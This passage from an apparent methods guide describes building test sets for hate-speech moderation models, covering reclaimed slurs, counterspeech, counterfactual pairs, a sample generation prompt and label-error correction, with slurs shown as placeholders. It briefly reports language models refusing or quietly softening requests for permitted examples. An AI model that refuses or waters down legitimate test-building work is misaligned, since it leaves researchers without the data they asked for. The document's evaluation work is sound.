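Board decisions can't supply a whole test set. The Arabic post, the Argentine poem and the five posts in the Board's 2026 decision all went back online, so they provide permitted examples but no controls. Older decisions also apply older wording. In 2022, Meta's exception covered quoting hate speech to "raise awareness", while the current text mentions condemning and reporting. But Meta restored the Hindi history lesson, partly because people sometimes use the slur to raise awareness of Dalit struggles. Meta's recent decisions support educational examples better than its published rule does.

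The Arabic case also shows why generated examples could be useful to Meta itself. The Board had recommended that Meta measure how accurately it applies its exceptions. One of Meta's concerns was that it couldn't easily identify a sample of posts that fell under them. A tester who writes examples to fit each condition doesn't have to find such posts first.

### HateModerate, an earlier test of individual rules

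Zheng and colleagues had already tested moderation models against a platform's rules one at a time. Of the 7,704 examples in HateModerate, their dataset for Facebook's 41 guidelines of November 2022, 4,796 are hateful and 2,908 are not. They built it with 28 computer science graduate students in six steps:

1. Annotators searched existing datasets for hateful posts that matched each guideline.
2. They filled gaps with posts that they wrote themselves or generated with GPT-3.
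3. Sixteen further annotators checked the matches, and a single rejection was enough to remove a post.
4. A program retrieved the non-hateful posts that most resembled the hateful ones for each guideline.
5. The researchers filled gaps in this half too, mostly with GPT-3.
6. Four more annotators checked whether each non-hateful post was relevant to its guideline.

The researchers measured agreement between annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.521 for the hateful examples and 0.809 for the non-hateful ones. The annotators in the last step judged only relevance, so the higher figure doesn't mean that they agreed on what Facebook permits. The non-hateful labels came largely from DynaHate, which has its own definition of hate. GPT-4 and one annotator then sorted the non-hateful examples into types, which led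 the researchers to remove about 3.6% of them as mislabeled hateful posts.

The tested models are from 2023 or earlier, so the results are out of date. The table shows the share of non-hateful examples that each model flagged. Tier 1 contains the guidelines on the most severe hate speech.

| Tier | OpenAI Moderation API | Perspective API (threshold 0.5) | Perspective API (threshold 0.7) | Cardiff NLP model | Facebook model |
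|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 65% | 43% | 39% | 52% |
| 2 | 24% | 74% | 55% | 40% | 69% |
| 3 | 27% | 54% | 35% | 33% | 39% |
| 4 | 17% | 50% | 39% | 36% | 40% |

These rates are high partly because the researchers deliberately chose non-hateful posts that resembled hateful ones. Raising Perspective's threshold cut its wrongful flags in every tier, but in tier 2 it also increased the share of hateful posts missed from 34% to 60%. Among non-hateful posts, the models did worst on attacks against unprotected targets and on counter-hate, such as a sentence that quotes a call to kill Muslims and rejects it. Counter-hate is the type closest to a platform exception for condemnation.

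HateModerate doesn't test the exceptions for slurs, though. Its 41 guidelines omit Facebook's ban on slurs and the exceptions for reclaimed and condemning use, although all three were already in Facebook's policy in 2022. One guideline, on social exclusion, does mention an exception for gender-based health and support groups. But the researchers chose that guideline's non-hateful examples as they chose all the others, by their similarity to hateful posts, and wrote none specifically to meet the exception.

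Meta has since dropped its guidelines on blaming a group for the coronavirus and comparing women to household objects. It still forbids insults about mental illness but now allows them when they are based on gender or sexual orientation. A post calling gay people mentally ill would have been a correct example of a violation in 2022, but a model that flagged it today would be ignoring an exception.

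## Generating permitted examples with a language model

Once a tester has split an exception into conditions, a language model can write examples for each one. A careless prompt easily produces friendly sentences that lack the sensitive term, and these can't test the exception. This happened in a 2024 test set adapted from an older one built from templates.

### From templates to generated tests

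Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) built *HATECHECK*, a set of 29 tests for hate speech detectors. Each test covers one function, such as recognising a threat or allowing a reclaimed slur. They chose the functions by reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. Eighteen tests contain hateful texts, and the other 11 contain harmless texts that resemble them.

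A program produced most of the cases by filling templates such as "You are just a [SLUR] to me" with slurs or the names of seven groups. Five annotators judged each of the 3,901 cases. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the researchers removed the case and every other case from the same template, which left 3,728. They wrote the reclaimed-slur cases by hand, and people they knew from the relevant groups confirmed that each one was valid and realistic.

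Templates produce repetitive text and miss themes specific to hate against one group. In *GPT-HATECHECK*, Jin, Wanner and Shvets (2024) therefore had GPT-3.5 write new cases for 24 of the functions, leaving out the five on spelling variations. They requested 40 messages for each combination of function and target group, then filtered the messages with an entailment model, which judges whether a statement follows from a text.

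One function covers harmless sentences that negate a hateful statement. GPT-3.5 wrote "Trans rights are not a threat to society" for it, and the filter worked as follows:

1. The entailment model judged whether the statement "That text contains a negation" follows from the message.
2. A program deleted the negation, leaving "Trans rights are a threat to society".
3. The entailment model judged whether the shortened message contains hate speech against the target group.
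4. A general check, which most functions share, asked whether the message is about that group.

The message passed and stayed in the dataset. Another candidate, "Women deserve to be celebrated and empowered", failed the first check because it contains no negation. Across all functions, the filter removed about 19% of candidates, leaving 4,731 of 5,874.

Jin and colleagues had people check 951 of the candidates, 795 about trans people and 156 about no protected group. The table shows how often the checkers agreed with the intended label or function.

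| What people judged | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful or not (crowd workers) | 91.48% | 92.65% |
| Fits the intended function (one expert) | 83.28% | 88.57% |
| Fits the intended function (crowd workers) | 76.77% | 78.57% |

The crowd workers' judgments about function are nearly useless. Their agreement, measured with Fleiss' kappa, was 0.05, barely better than chance. All three workers agreed on 49.3% of the messages. The published figures imply that they answered yes about 77% of the time, and random answers at that rate would have been unanimous for about 47% of the messages. The claim that the messages fit their functions therefore depends on the expert, a single PhD student.

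### Reclaimed slurs without a slur

Jin and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 struggled particularly with two functions, reclaimed slurs and harmless words that look or sound like slurs. For reclaimed slurs, it generated "I love being a proud trans individual!", which contains no slur. For harmless words, it generated "I hope you have a transparent and fulfilling day!", apparently because "transparent" begins with "trans".

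The sentence about being trans got through because of three separate mistakes:

- The list of slurs in the prompt included "trans" itself, and the list for gay people included "LGBTQ". Jin and colleagues attribute these lists to HateCheck, but the slurs in HateCheck's paper include neither word.
- The filter for reclaimed slurs checked that the message was about the speaker or the speaker's group and that its tone wasn't negative. It never checked for a slur.
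- The instructions for crowd workers accepted a group name in place of a slur, and gave "I'm proud to be a trans" as a correct example.

A simple text search against a correct list would have caught the sentence. Reclaimed slurs were not among the five functions with the most rejected candidates, although Jin and colleagues name them as one of the two that GPT-3.5 handled worst. They suggest people may have to write the cases when most generated ones are unusable.

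The generated harmless cases were also easier for HateBERT, a hate speech detector from 2021 that Jin and colleagues ran on both datasets. Of the 11 harmless functions, HateBERT was less accurate on HateCheck's cases for seven and on the generated cases for three, with one tie. On average, it gave HateCheck's harmless cases a hate score of 0.633 and the generated ones 0.356. It also scored HateCheck's hateful cases higher (0.911 against 0.765), so the gap is partly a general difference between the datasets. Still, mild examples can make a moderation model seem less prone to wrongful flags than it is.

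### Refusals and softened wording

GPT-3.5 is obsolete, but newer generators can also avoid offensive words. They may refuse, or they may comply but tone the text down, which is harder to notice. In *What's Taboo for You?* (2025), Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write three paraphrases of each of 23,347 web sentences that contained slurs and other sensitive expressions. It refused only 232 of the 70,041 requests (0.3%). Linguists rated a sample of originals and paraphrases without knowing which were which. Only 37.9% of the derogatory sentences stayed derogatory, and 15.6% of the sentences rated taboo, the most offensive category, stayed taboo.

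In one of the original sentences, the writer greets somebody with a slur. The three paraphrases begin "Hello, individual", "Hey, individual" and "Hey there". None of them keeps the slur, so a tester couldn't use them as examples of its affectionate use. However, the researchers had asked only for a paraphrase, and the model should keep the term more often if the prompt requires it.

A text search can detect when a generated example omits the sensitive term, but not when the example's tone has been softened. "I'm a proud [slur] and I celebrate everyone's journey" contains the term but reads like a campaign slogan. A test set full of such sentences would leave out the teasing and rough jokes that a moderation model is more likely to get wrong.

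Refusal rates differ widely between models. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaHate*, sent 155,380 prompts to each of eight language models, asking for short monologues about 34 identity groups. Llama 3.1 8B gave a usable answer to 99.2% of the prompts, and Claude 3 Haiku to 12.3%. Half of the prompts asked for positive views and half for negative ones. The rates combine the two, so they don't show how often a model refuses to write something positive.

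Some refusals are also hard to recognise. After removing answers with typical refusal phrases, Zhang and colleagues classed a further 8.6% of outputs as disguised refusals, including disclaimers and general remarks about hate speech in place of the monologue. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) reports that a language model detected refusals better than keyword matching did. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) uses a keyword check first, then a language model for the unclear answers. In one unclear answer, a model declined to write a tweet that mocked people and offered a "positive, inclusive, and respectful" one instead.

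Such offers can confuse human readers too. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026), the answers that two annotators labelled inconsistently included some that declined and then proposed "a more polite version". These offers are especially confusing when a tester is looking for permitted examples, because a positive and respectful message looks like what the tester requested.

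The models that Ferrara and Zhang tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates they found may not apply to current generators. A tester can check this with a pilot of about 50 requests, counting refusals, missing terms and softened messages separately for each term. If the generator mainly refuses requests for certain slurs, the finished set will have too few examples with those slurs. The tester can then try another generator or write those examples by hand.

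### Choosing the terms

The tester should settle the list of terms before seeing how the moderation model reacts to them. For its hateful cases, HateCheck used the slurs that users of the website Hatebase had logged most often, usually three per group. Slurs that are common as insults haven't necessarily been reclaimed, so Röttger and colleagues selected slurs separately for the reclaimed cases. Following concerns raised in the interviews, they chose slurs that Black communities, gay communities and women have reclaimed.

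Dictionaries offer a wider choice of terms. Ferrara and colleagues collected 599 expressions from four specialised sources, including an LGBT lexicon and two slang dictionaries, and checked the definitions against general dictionaries. A tester could take the terms from such a collection that have a documented use meeting the condition, and draw the final list from them at random. Group names and harmless lookalikes belong on a separate list, since they don't test the exception.

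### A prompt for one condition

The prompt below generates examples that meet one condition of Twitch's exception, the empowering use of a slur. The generator writes "[slur]" as a placeholder, and a program replaces it with the actual word before the test.

| Line of the prompt | Purpose |
|---|---|
| These messages will test whether moderation software wrongly blocks them. | Explains the request truthfully, which may prevent some refusals |
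| Write 10 messages for the chat of a live stream. | Sets the format and keeps the batch small |
| In each message, a lesbian calls herself a [slur] with pride. | Describes one condition, so that the tester knows what each example tests |
| [slur] stands for a word that many lesbians have reclaimed. Use it once, as a singular noun, and do not replace it. | Lets a program check for the term and insert it without grammatical errors |
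| The pride must be clear from the message alone. | Covers Twitch's requirement of clear intent |
| Do not insult anyone, and do not discuss or quote the word. | Keeps out violating texts and examples of other exceptions |
| In five messages, the writer says that she is a lesbian. | Allows a comparison between stated and unstated identity |
| Include jokes, memories and replies to other viewers. | Spreads the examples over different situations |
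| Use 3 to 25 words and write as people type in chat. Avoid slogans. | Works against polished, softened text |
| Do not repeat or reword these messages: (earlier messages). | Reduces duplicates between batches |
| If you cannot meet a requirement, write SKIP. | Makes refusals easy to count |
| Return a JSON list. | Lets a program read the answer |

A good result would be "three years married today and still the loudest [slur] on our street". "Everyone should be proud of who they are" fails the text search because it doesn't contain the slur. "My neighbour calls me a [slur] and I just wave" passes the search but fails the condition, because the neighbour is the one using the word. Detecting this error requires a reader or a more careful automated check.

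A sentence written with the placeholder may suit one slur but sound absurd with another, because some slurs work only as nouns and some belong to a particular region or generation. Jin and colleagues put the actual slurs in the prompt, which lets the generator fit the sentence to the word but makes it more likely to refuse or soften the sentence. A pilot can compare the two approaches. If a placeholder is used, someone who knows the slur should read the sentence after it is inserted.

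### Policy text, sample posts and personas

The prompt above doesn't include Twitch's policy. The AutoMod audit included the exception in its prompt, and most of its published sentences didn't need an exception to be permitted. Including the whole clause leaves the generator to select which parts matter, a choice the tester should make. The generator may also copy the policy's vocabulary. A sentence about how "empowering" a word feels would be unusually easy to classify for a moderation model prompted with the policy, because the model could match "empowering" to the same word in the rule.

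Leaving the policy out is also risky because the generator's examples may fall on the wrong side of the boundary. The tester can address this by turning each requirement into a plain instruction, as in the line about clear pride, and giving the policy only to the people who check the labels. Jin and colleagues started with HateCheck's definition of each function and added to it only where necessary. They reworded unclear definitions, then added a sample message, and listed slurs for the functions that involve them. They developed the prompts on small batches for one target group and froze them before generating the rest.

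Sample posts show the generator how people write, but it may copy them too closely. The GPT-HateCheck prompt for reclaimed slurs included the sample "I'm proud to be a [SLUR]", and the generated post "I love being a proud trans individual!" is little more than a variation on it. In *SLURG* (2025), a study of generated forum posts with faulty arguments, vocabulary became more varied with more annotated samples in the prompt. A measure of how many words occurred only once rose from 0.762 to 0.852. But annotators found the posts from the prompts with the most samples less realistic.

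Human-written posts on reclaimed slurs are available in the corpus of 300 that Chance and Chang used. Its annotators distinguished reclamation out of pride from insular reclamation, which is use within the group. They also chose among eight contexts:

- discussion of identity
- discussion of the slur
- counterspeech
- quotation
- recollection
- sarcasm
- newly coined words
- sexualisation

A tester could show the generator two or three sample posts at a time and change them with every batch, so that the generated texts don't all imitate the same post. Quotation and counterspeech usually fall under the exception for condemning slurs, so they need their own prompt. The tester should exclude the sample posts from any later comparison between generated and human-written texts.

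A persona is a short description of the imagined speaker, such as "a retired bus driver who teases her oldest friends". Zhang and colleagues built a pool of 457,000 personas, more than half of them from hostile posts on the forum 4chan, and selected 2,285 that differed strongly from one another. GPT-4o-mini's outputs varied more with personas than without them. The average distance between two outputs was 0.58 with personas and 0.42 without, where 0 means that a language model represents the two texts identically. The more two personas differed, the more their outputs tended to differ.

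This is good evidence that personas add variety, but Zhang and colleagues were making training data for hate speech detectors, not testing exceptions. They acknowledge that reclaimed slurs and quotations are hard to label. Annotators took 59% of the generated texts for human writing, compared with 77.5% of real posts. For permitted examples, the tester doesn't need hostile personas and should describe ordinary members of the group that the exception protects.

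Personas can also distort a comparison. In *Socio-Culturally Aware Evaluation Framework for LLM-Based Content Moderation*, Kumar, Kholkar and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo write posts as 19 personas with different ages, religions, jobs and nationalities. They report that some models wrote disproportionately hateful content for certain cultural personas. If each slur had its own personas, a difference in flag rates between slurs might come from the personas. The same personas should therefore be used for every term.

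The persona is not part of the moderation model's input, so the message itself must include any fact about the speaker that the exception depends on.

### Temperature, numbers and duplicates

Temperature controls how much chance affects the generator's choice of words. At 0, the generator nearly always picks the most likely next word, so repeated requests give similar answers. Jin and colleagues used 0 while they developed their prompts and 0.5 for the final dataset. Zhang and colleagues used 0.7, and Kumar and colleagues used 0.9. These studies don't establish a best value for permitted examples, and a high temperature can't replace varied situations and speakers. The tester should record the temperature and the exact version of the generator, and save every output, because companies withdraw old models.

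Small batches are more reliable than large ones. *Generating Public Health Responses using Survey-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) describes sending ten requests for ten items each because a single request for 100 produced inconsistent numbers. *STILTS-NLI* (2026), which covers commands for a data-processing program, reports that when asked for more than 20 examples at a time, models released after August 2025 wrote a script that cycled through the options. Such a script would bring back the repetitive templates that a generator is supposed to replace.

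The number of terms matters more than the number of sentences per term, because a moderation model can treat each term differently. In HateCheck's original 2021 results, one model correctly passed all 15 reclaimed uses of one slur but wrongly flagged all 16 reclaimed uses of another. Testing more sentences with the first slur would not have exposed the errors on the second, so for a set of 200 examples, 40 terms with five sentences each would be better than ten terms with 20 each. Few languages have 40 widely reclaimed slurs, so a test of reclaimed use will often need more sentences per term and separate results for each term.

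The tester also needs spare drafts. At the rejection rate of GPT-HateCheck's filter, 200 usable examples would take about 250 drafts. Examples of reclaimed slurs will probably take more, because that filter let through sentences with no slur, which the tester would also have to discard.

Listing earlier messages in the prompt prevents some repetition. *How do Language Models Generate Slang* (2025) gives a prompt that does the same for slang, with a list of existing words that the generator must not repeat. The list gets long, though, and the generator may still reword old ideas, so the tester should remove near-duplicates afterwards:

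1. Put the same placeholder in every draft, so that two copies of a sentence with different slurs count as duplicates.
2. Use an embedding model to turn each draft into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. Go through the drafts in order, and keep each one only if it is not too similar to any draft already kept.

Zhang and colleagues used the last two steps on their personas from 4chan. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and dropped any persona that scored 0.9 or higher against one they had already kept. This removed 15.7% of 305,616 personas. The same cut-off may not suit chat messages, which are much shorter, so the tester should read some pairs that score just above and below it, then adjust it if necessary.

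The search for duplicates should compare only examples from the same condition. "Still a proud [slur]" and "Still a worthless [slur]" may have nearly identical embeddings, but the first is a permitted example and the second could be its violating control.

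## Building pairs that differ only in the term or only in its use

"Still a proud [slur]" and "Still a worthless [slur]" form a counterfactual pair that differs in one word. The conclusions a tester can draw from such a pair depend on what the tester changed.

Twitch's rules permit the sentence "We [slur]s are the best thing about this town" if the exception covers the slur. "We" places the speaker in the group, and the praise makes the intent clear. A tester can build three kinds of pair from this sentence.

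| Kind of pair | One text | The other text | What a different decision shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term pair | "We lesbians are the best thing about this town." | "We [slur]s are the best thing about this town." | The word itself affects the decision |
| Use pair | "We [slur]s are the best thing about this town." | "You [slur]s are the worst thing about this town." | The way the speaker uses the word affects the decision |
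| Group pair | "We lesbians are the best thing about this town." | "We Muslims are the best thing about this town." | The model treats the two groups differently |

Only the use pair tests the exception directly, because both texts contain the same slur but the policy permits one and forbids the other. A term pair can show that a slur caused a wrongful flag, but a model that permits both texts may allow the slur everywhere. The group pair contains no slur, so the exception doesn't apply to it.

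### Term pairs

Both texts in the term pair above are allowed, so a model that flags only the version with the slur has made an error caused by that word. This conclusion holds only if the tester starts from a permitted sentence, which was not the case for the slur swaps in the AutoMod audit.

If the model flags both versions, it may be reacting to any mention of lesbians or to something else in the sentence. Testing "We bakers are the best thing about this town" helps to distinguish the two. A model that passes this sentence but flags the versions about lesbians is reacting to the group's name.

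Language models can also rewrite real hateful posts to remove the hate but keep the meaning. *LLM in the Loop* (2025) describes a dataset of such rewrites and reports that language models produced them about as well as human annotators did. But the method is a poor source of examples of permitted slur use, because the easiest way to make a post less hateful is to delete the slur.

### Group pairs

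In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) used group pairs to audit five commercial moderation services (Perspective API and one each from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI). They ran the pairs in the spring of 2024 and again that summer, with consistent results. The findings describe the services as they were in 2024, but the method is still in use.

The researchers drew up 34 pairs of terms that they considered neutral. Each pair matched a word for a marginalised group with a word for a dominant one, such as "gay" with "straight" or "Muslim" with "Christian". They then swapped the terms in two collections of sentences. Templates such as "Being gay is great" supplied 25,738 pairs, and human-written posts from a dataset called HateXplain supplied another 9,190. For each pair they calculated:

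gap = score with the dominant group − score with the marginalised group

A negative gap means that the service gave the sentence about the marginalised group a higher hate score. "Being Muslim is fun" averaged 0.42 across the services and "Being Christian is fun" averaged 0.36, a gap of −0.06. Users notice such a gap only if the flagging threshold falls between the two scores. A threshold of 0.4 would flag only the first sentence, while 0.5 would flag neither.

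LGBTQ+ terms had the most negative gaps in both collections and for every service. The word "gay" averaged −0.24. Amazon's service showed the strongest bias overall, against Muslim and Jewish terms, and OpenAI's showed the least. The gap for Latino terms was usually positive, meaning that the services scored the sentences about white people higher. Gaps were mostly larger in harmless sentences than in hateful ones. Hartmann and colleagues attribute this to the upper limit on the scores, because a hateful sentence already scores high and the group's name can't add much. Unequal treatment should therefore be easiest to see in permitted examples.

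The method assumes that the two terms are equally neutral and that neither interacts with the rest of the sentence. Equal neutrality is doubtful for some of the 34 pairs. "Queer" is a reclaimed slur, and the list matches "trans" with "straight", although many trans people are straight.

Interactions are harder to avoid. One published HateXplain example repeats the old antisemitic conspiracy theory that Jews run the government. The same claim about Christians has no such history, so a good service *should* score the two differently. In HateXplain, 85% of the sentences containing one of the marginalised terms had a hate label, so the problem may affect many pairs. It can also affect harmless sentences. "We straight people are the best thing about this town" sounds like a dig at gay people, while the version about lesbians doesn't sound like a dig at anyone.

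The dominant terms also differ in how high they score. In Hartmann and colleagues' illustration, "Being Black is fun" and "Being LGBTQIA+ is fun" both average 0.31, but the sentence with "White" scores 0.33 and the one with "Straight" scores 0.25. The gap is therefore +0.02 for Black people and −0.06 for LGBTQ+ people. A small gap can mean that a service reacts to both terms rather than to neither.

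The group pairs contain hardly any slurs, so they can't support the audit's further claim that the services suppress reclaimed slurs and counterspeech. That claim is based on a sample of 928 wrongly flagged texts that the researchers sorted by type. Counterspeech made up 6–9% of the errors, depending on the service, and reclaimed slurs together with harmless lookalikes made up 0–10%. These are shares of the errors, so they don't measure how often a service flags reclaimed slurs.

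*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) uses 421 HateCheck templates that exist in identical wording for seven groups, and compares each group with the average of the other six instead of with a dominant group. In September 2026, Wang and Song tested four current language models from Chinese developers on these sentences. All four scored at least 95% on HateCheck as a whole, averaged over hateful and harmless texts. But Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often.

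The models also had to explain their decisions. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike but called the same sentence hate speech when it was about trans people. Giving the models HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, didn't reliably close the gap. Part of the gap may come from how the group term interacts with the rest of the sentence, because "women like you" is a common way to address one person and "trans people like you" is not. But Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening", which can't be read as dislike of one person.

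GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of HateCheck's harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. When Wang and Song compared only sentences that differed in nothing but the group named, the gap between Black people and other groups shrank to 3.6 percentage points. Eight of the model's 13 false flags on sentences about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. Without the matched sentences, a failure to recognise reclaimed use would have looked like a broader bias against content about Black people.

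A language model can swap the groups and fix the grammar at the same time. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes two ways of doing this, letting the model choose the new group or giving it a fixed list. The list is better for a test because the tester can compare the same groups across all sentences. Swapping one group's slur for another's is less informative because it changes both the group and the word.

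#### Changing who speaks

The pairs described so far change which group a sentence is about. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) describes an experiment that kept a joke fixed and changed who told it and who heard it. The language models refused jokes from privileged speakers up to 67.5% more often.

A model that judges an ordinary joke differently depending on the speaker's stated group is treating speakers unequally, but the policy may call for different decisions when the message contains a reclaimed slur. "I'm gay and I love you, [slur]" and "I'm straight and I love you, [slur]" differ only in the speaker's stated group, which Twitch's enforcement notes count as relevant. The two messages may therefore differ in how the term is used, so the tester has to label each one under the policy before calling a difference in the model's decisions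 unfair.

Sometimes the author's identity matters but doesn't appear in the text. The annotators for *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* judged whether a moderation model should report a post if its author belonged to the group, and whether it should if the author did not. When the two answers differ, a model that sees only the text can't be right in both cases, so the post is unsuitable for a pair as it stands.

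### Use pairs

Gligorić and colleagues came close to testing use pairs in 2024. They asked models to classify hateful statements and experts' replies to them as hate speech or not. For example, one statement claims that Jews are born greedy, and the reply traces "the charge that Jews are born greedy" to medieval stereotypes.

| Model | Replies wrongly flagged | Hateful statements detected |
|---|---|---|
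| HateBERT, trained on ToxiGen | 24% | 22% |
| Perspective API (toxicity score) | 20% | 63% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11% | 78% |
| GPT-4 | 9% | 80% |

All these models are now obsolete. HateBERT flagged the replies about as often as the hate speech they answered. GPT-4 did much better, but it wrongly flagged replies more often when it had also misclassified a mention as a use. Across hate speech and misinformation, it flagged 15.8% of those replies and 4.5% of the others.

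Quotation marks did not seem to help. Among replies to hate speech, GPT-4 flagged 29% of those with quotation marks and 7% of those without. The published percentages are consistent with two of seven replies and six of 83, so this is weak evidence.

The researchers then changed GPT-4's prompt to explain the difference between use and mention, state that mentioning hateful language doesn't make a text hateful, give worked examples and tell the model to reason step by step. The wrongful-flag rate fell from 8.9% to 1.6%, while the detection rate fell only from 80.0% to 77.6%. The explanation alone, or the examples alone, reduced the wrongful-flag rate to about 5%.

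These were not strict counterfactual pairs, because each reply differs from the statement it answers in much more than how it uses the phrase. Expert replies tend to be calm and factual, so a model could correctly allow many of them just by recognising that tone. A tighter pair would be "He called her a [slur], and I was ashamed of him" and "He called her a [slur], and I was proud of him." Changing one word reverses the speaker's attitude, and the tone is too similar for a model to rely on.

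Newer models still make this kind of error. In Wang and Song's tests, MiniMax M3.1 Flash wrongly flagged 27 (16%) of the 173 HateCheck texts that quote hate speech to oppose it. Its explanations mentioned the quotation but still described the derogatory phrase as objectionable. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports similar mistakes by conventional classifiers on tweets that quoted or mentioned hate. Chance and Chang compared reclaimed and derogatory posts containing the same slurs, but people had written these posts separately rather than as pairs.

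*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes use pairs generated to train a safety classifier for AI systems, with 155,769 harmless "twins" of harmful texts. A twin keeps the topic and the sensitive vocabulary and is meant to differ only in intent. But each twin also names four to six real laws, court cases, institutions or the like, and ends with a statement that it must not give operational detail. A classifier could learn to rely on these features instead of the intent.

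If every permitted example in a test contains "proud" and no violating control does, a model can get a perfect score by looking for "proud". The tester can find such words by counting which ones appear mostly in the permitted examples or mostly in the controls, and then rewrite some of the texts. A few controls should contain "proud" too, as in "I'm proud to say I've never hired a [slur]."

#### What the pairing adds

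The share of pairs in which a model gets both texts right may add little to its separate accuracy rates on permitted and violating texts. Suppose a model passes 60% of the permitted examples and flags 90% of the violating controls. If its errors on the two sets are unrelated, it will get both texts right in 54% of the pairs (0.6 × 0.9). Wang and Song found that multiplying the two rates predicted the actual share to within 0.8 percentage points, on pairs from HateCheck and on pairs of movie reviews.

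A separate score for pairs therefore adds little. Pairing is useful because the two examples in a pair have nearly the same topic, length and wording, so these can't explain much of a difference in flag rates. Pairing also allows a more sensitive statistical test.

### The conflict between a small edit and a real change of meaning

The smaller the edit, the easier it is to tell what the model reacted to. But the edit also has to turn a permitted text into a violating one, and a small edit often doesn't. The use pair at the start of this section changed two words, "We" to "You" and "best" to "worst". The table shows all four combinations of these words.

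| | "...are the best thing about this town" | "...are the worst thing about this town" |
|---|---|---|
| "We [slur]s..." | Permitted: group pride | Borderline: may be a joke at the speaker's own expense |
| "You [slur]s..." | Borderline: praise, perhaps from an outsider | Violating: an attack on the group |

Changing either word alone produces a borderline text. Changing both produces a clear violation, but the tester can't tell which change made the difference. Running all four versions shows the effect of each word. A model that flags both "You" sentences and neither "We" sentence is relying on the pronoun, and it would have passed the original pair for a poor reason.

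#### How often automatic edits fail

Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023), in *People Make Better Edits*, measured how often automatic edits fail to change a text's label. They asked ChatGPT and Flan-T5, another language model, to reverse the labels of texts from sexism and hate speech datasets with minimal changes. They also used Polyjuice, an older tool whose general-purpose edits might or might not reverse the label. Two of the researchers then labelled 600 edited texts without looking at the originals. The edits had not changed the label in 57% of the texts on sexism and 70% of those on hate speech. For ChatGPT's edits alone, the figures were 14% and 42%.

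The average size of the edits helps to explain this. The table gives it in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Editor | Sexism | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Polyjuice | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Flan-T5 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| People | 2.4 | 6.7 |
| ChatGPT | 11.6 | 14.5 |

Flan-T5 changed "Men are more willing to take risks than women" to "less willing", a tiny edit that still left a generalisation about the sexes. ChatGPT turned "I do not like female engineering teachers" into a statement that the writer had no preference for either sex, which removed the sexism but rewrote most of the sentence. People made small edits where these were enough and larger ones for hate speech.

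To find out which edits make good training data, Sen and colleagues trained detectors on original and edited texts, then tested them on datasets from other sources. Detectors trained with human edits did best on hate speech, and those trained with a mix of human and automatic edits did best on sexism. The comparison was somewhat uneven because earlier researchers had removed invalid human edits, while Sen and colleagues left the automatic ones unchecked to see how a fully automatic process would do.

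The failure rates apply to testing, although the ranking of the detectors doesn't. A detector may learn reasonably well from data with some wrong labels, but every wrong label in a test directly affects the result. Suppose a generator turns 100 attacks into supposedly permitted examples, but 42 are still hateful. A perfect moderation model would flag those 42, so the tester would report a wrongful-flag rate of 42% when the true rate is zero.

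#### Whether newer models do better

Models newer than the 2023 version of ChatGPT had similar trouble. In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had five models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families edit texts to change their labels, and asked 90 people to label the results. For movie reviews, where praise had to become criticism or the reverse, the label had changed in only 42% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and prompting method. Language models that checked the same kind of edits often counted too many as successful. In one setting, people found that 42% of the edits by Llama 3 70B had worked, while the model's own labels gave a figure of about 86%.

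Other studies examine a related task, in which a model edits a text to change its own classification of it. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) reports that leading models nearly always succeeded when they could edit freely, but their edits were far larger than necessary. When asked for the smallest possible edit, the models usually changed too little to alter the classification.

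*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from the same two families as Wang and colleagues. The success rate was about 12 percentage points higher with each doubling of model size. Telling the models to identify the decisive words before editing them made the edits smaller and better aimed, but less likely to work.

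These two studies show that the conflict persisted as models grew, but neither resolves the tester's question. The texts in a use pair must actually differ under the policy, and a model can change its own classification of a text without changing what the text means to a reader. None of this work covers the newest generators, so a tester should measure the failure rate in a pilot.

#### A procedure for use pairs

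The evidence favours asking for several edits of different sizes instead of a single minimal one:

1. Start with a permitted example that people have already checked.
2. Choose the condition that the control should break, such as empowering use.
3. Ask the generator for five or six rewrites that keep the slur, ranging from one changed word to a new clause.
4. Have people label the rewrites without seeing the original.
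5. Keep the rewrite with the fewest changes among those that clearly violate the policy.

The smallest rewrite of "Miss you already, you daft [slur]" might be "Missed you already, you daft [slur]", but that doesn't change how the slur is used. "Won't miss you, you daft [slur]" could still be teasing. "Good riddance, you filthy [slur]" changes more words but is clearly hostile, so it would be the control.

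The generator may refuse more often in step 3 than it did with the permitted examples, because it has to write an attack. The edits are short enough to write by hand instead. If no rewrite gets a clear label, the permitted example can stay in the test without a partner and count towards the wrongful-flag rate, but not towards any comparison between pairs.

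## Checking that the generated examples are valid

Someone has to read the generated examples, because a generator prompted for a permitted message may not write one. Wrong labels are the most obvious problem, but a correctly labeled example can also be a poor test of the exception.

### Wrong labels

Suppose a share *e* of the supposedly permitted examples really violate the policy, and the moderation model flags these at a rate *r*. The observed wrongful-flag rate *f* then includes some flags that were correct:

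f = (1 − e) × true rate + e × r

Solving for the true rate gives:

true wrongful-flag rate = (f − e × r) ÷ (1 − e)

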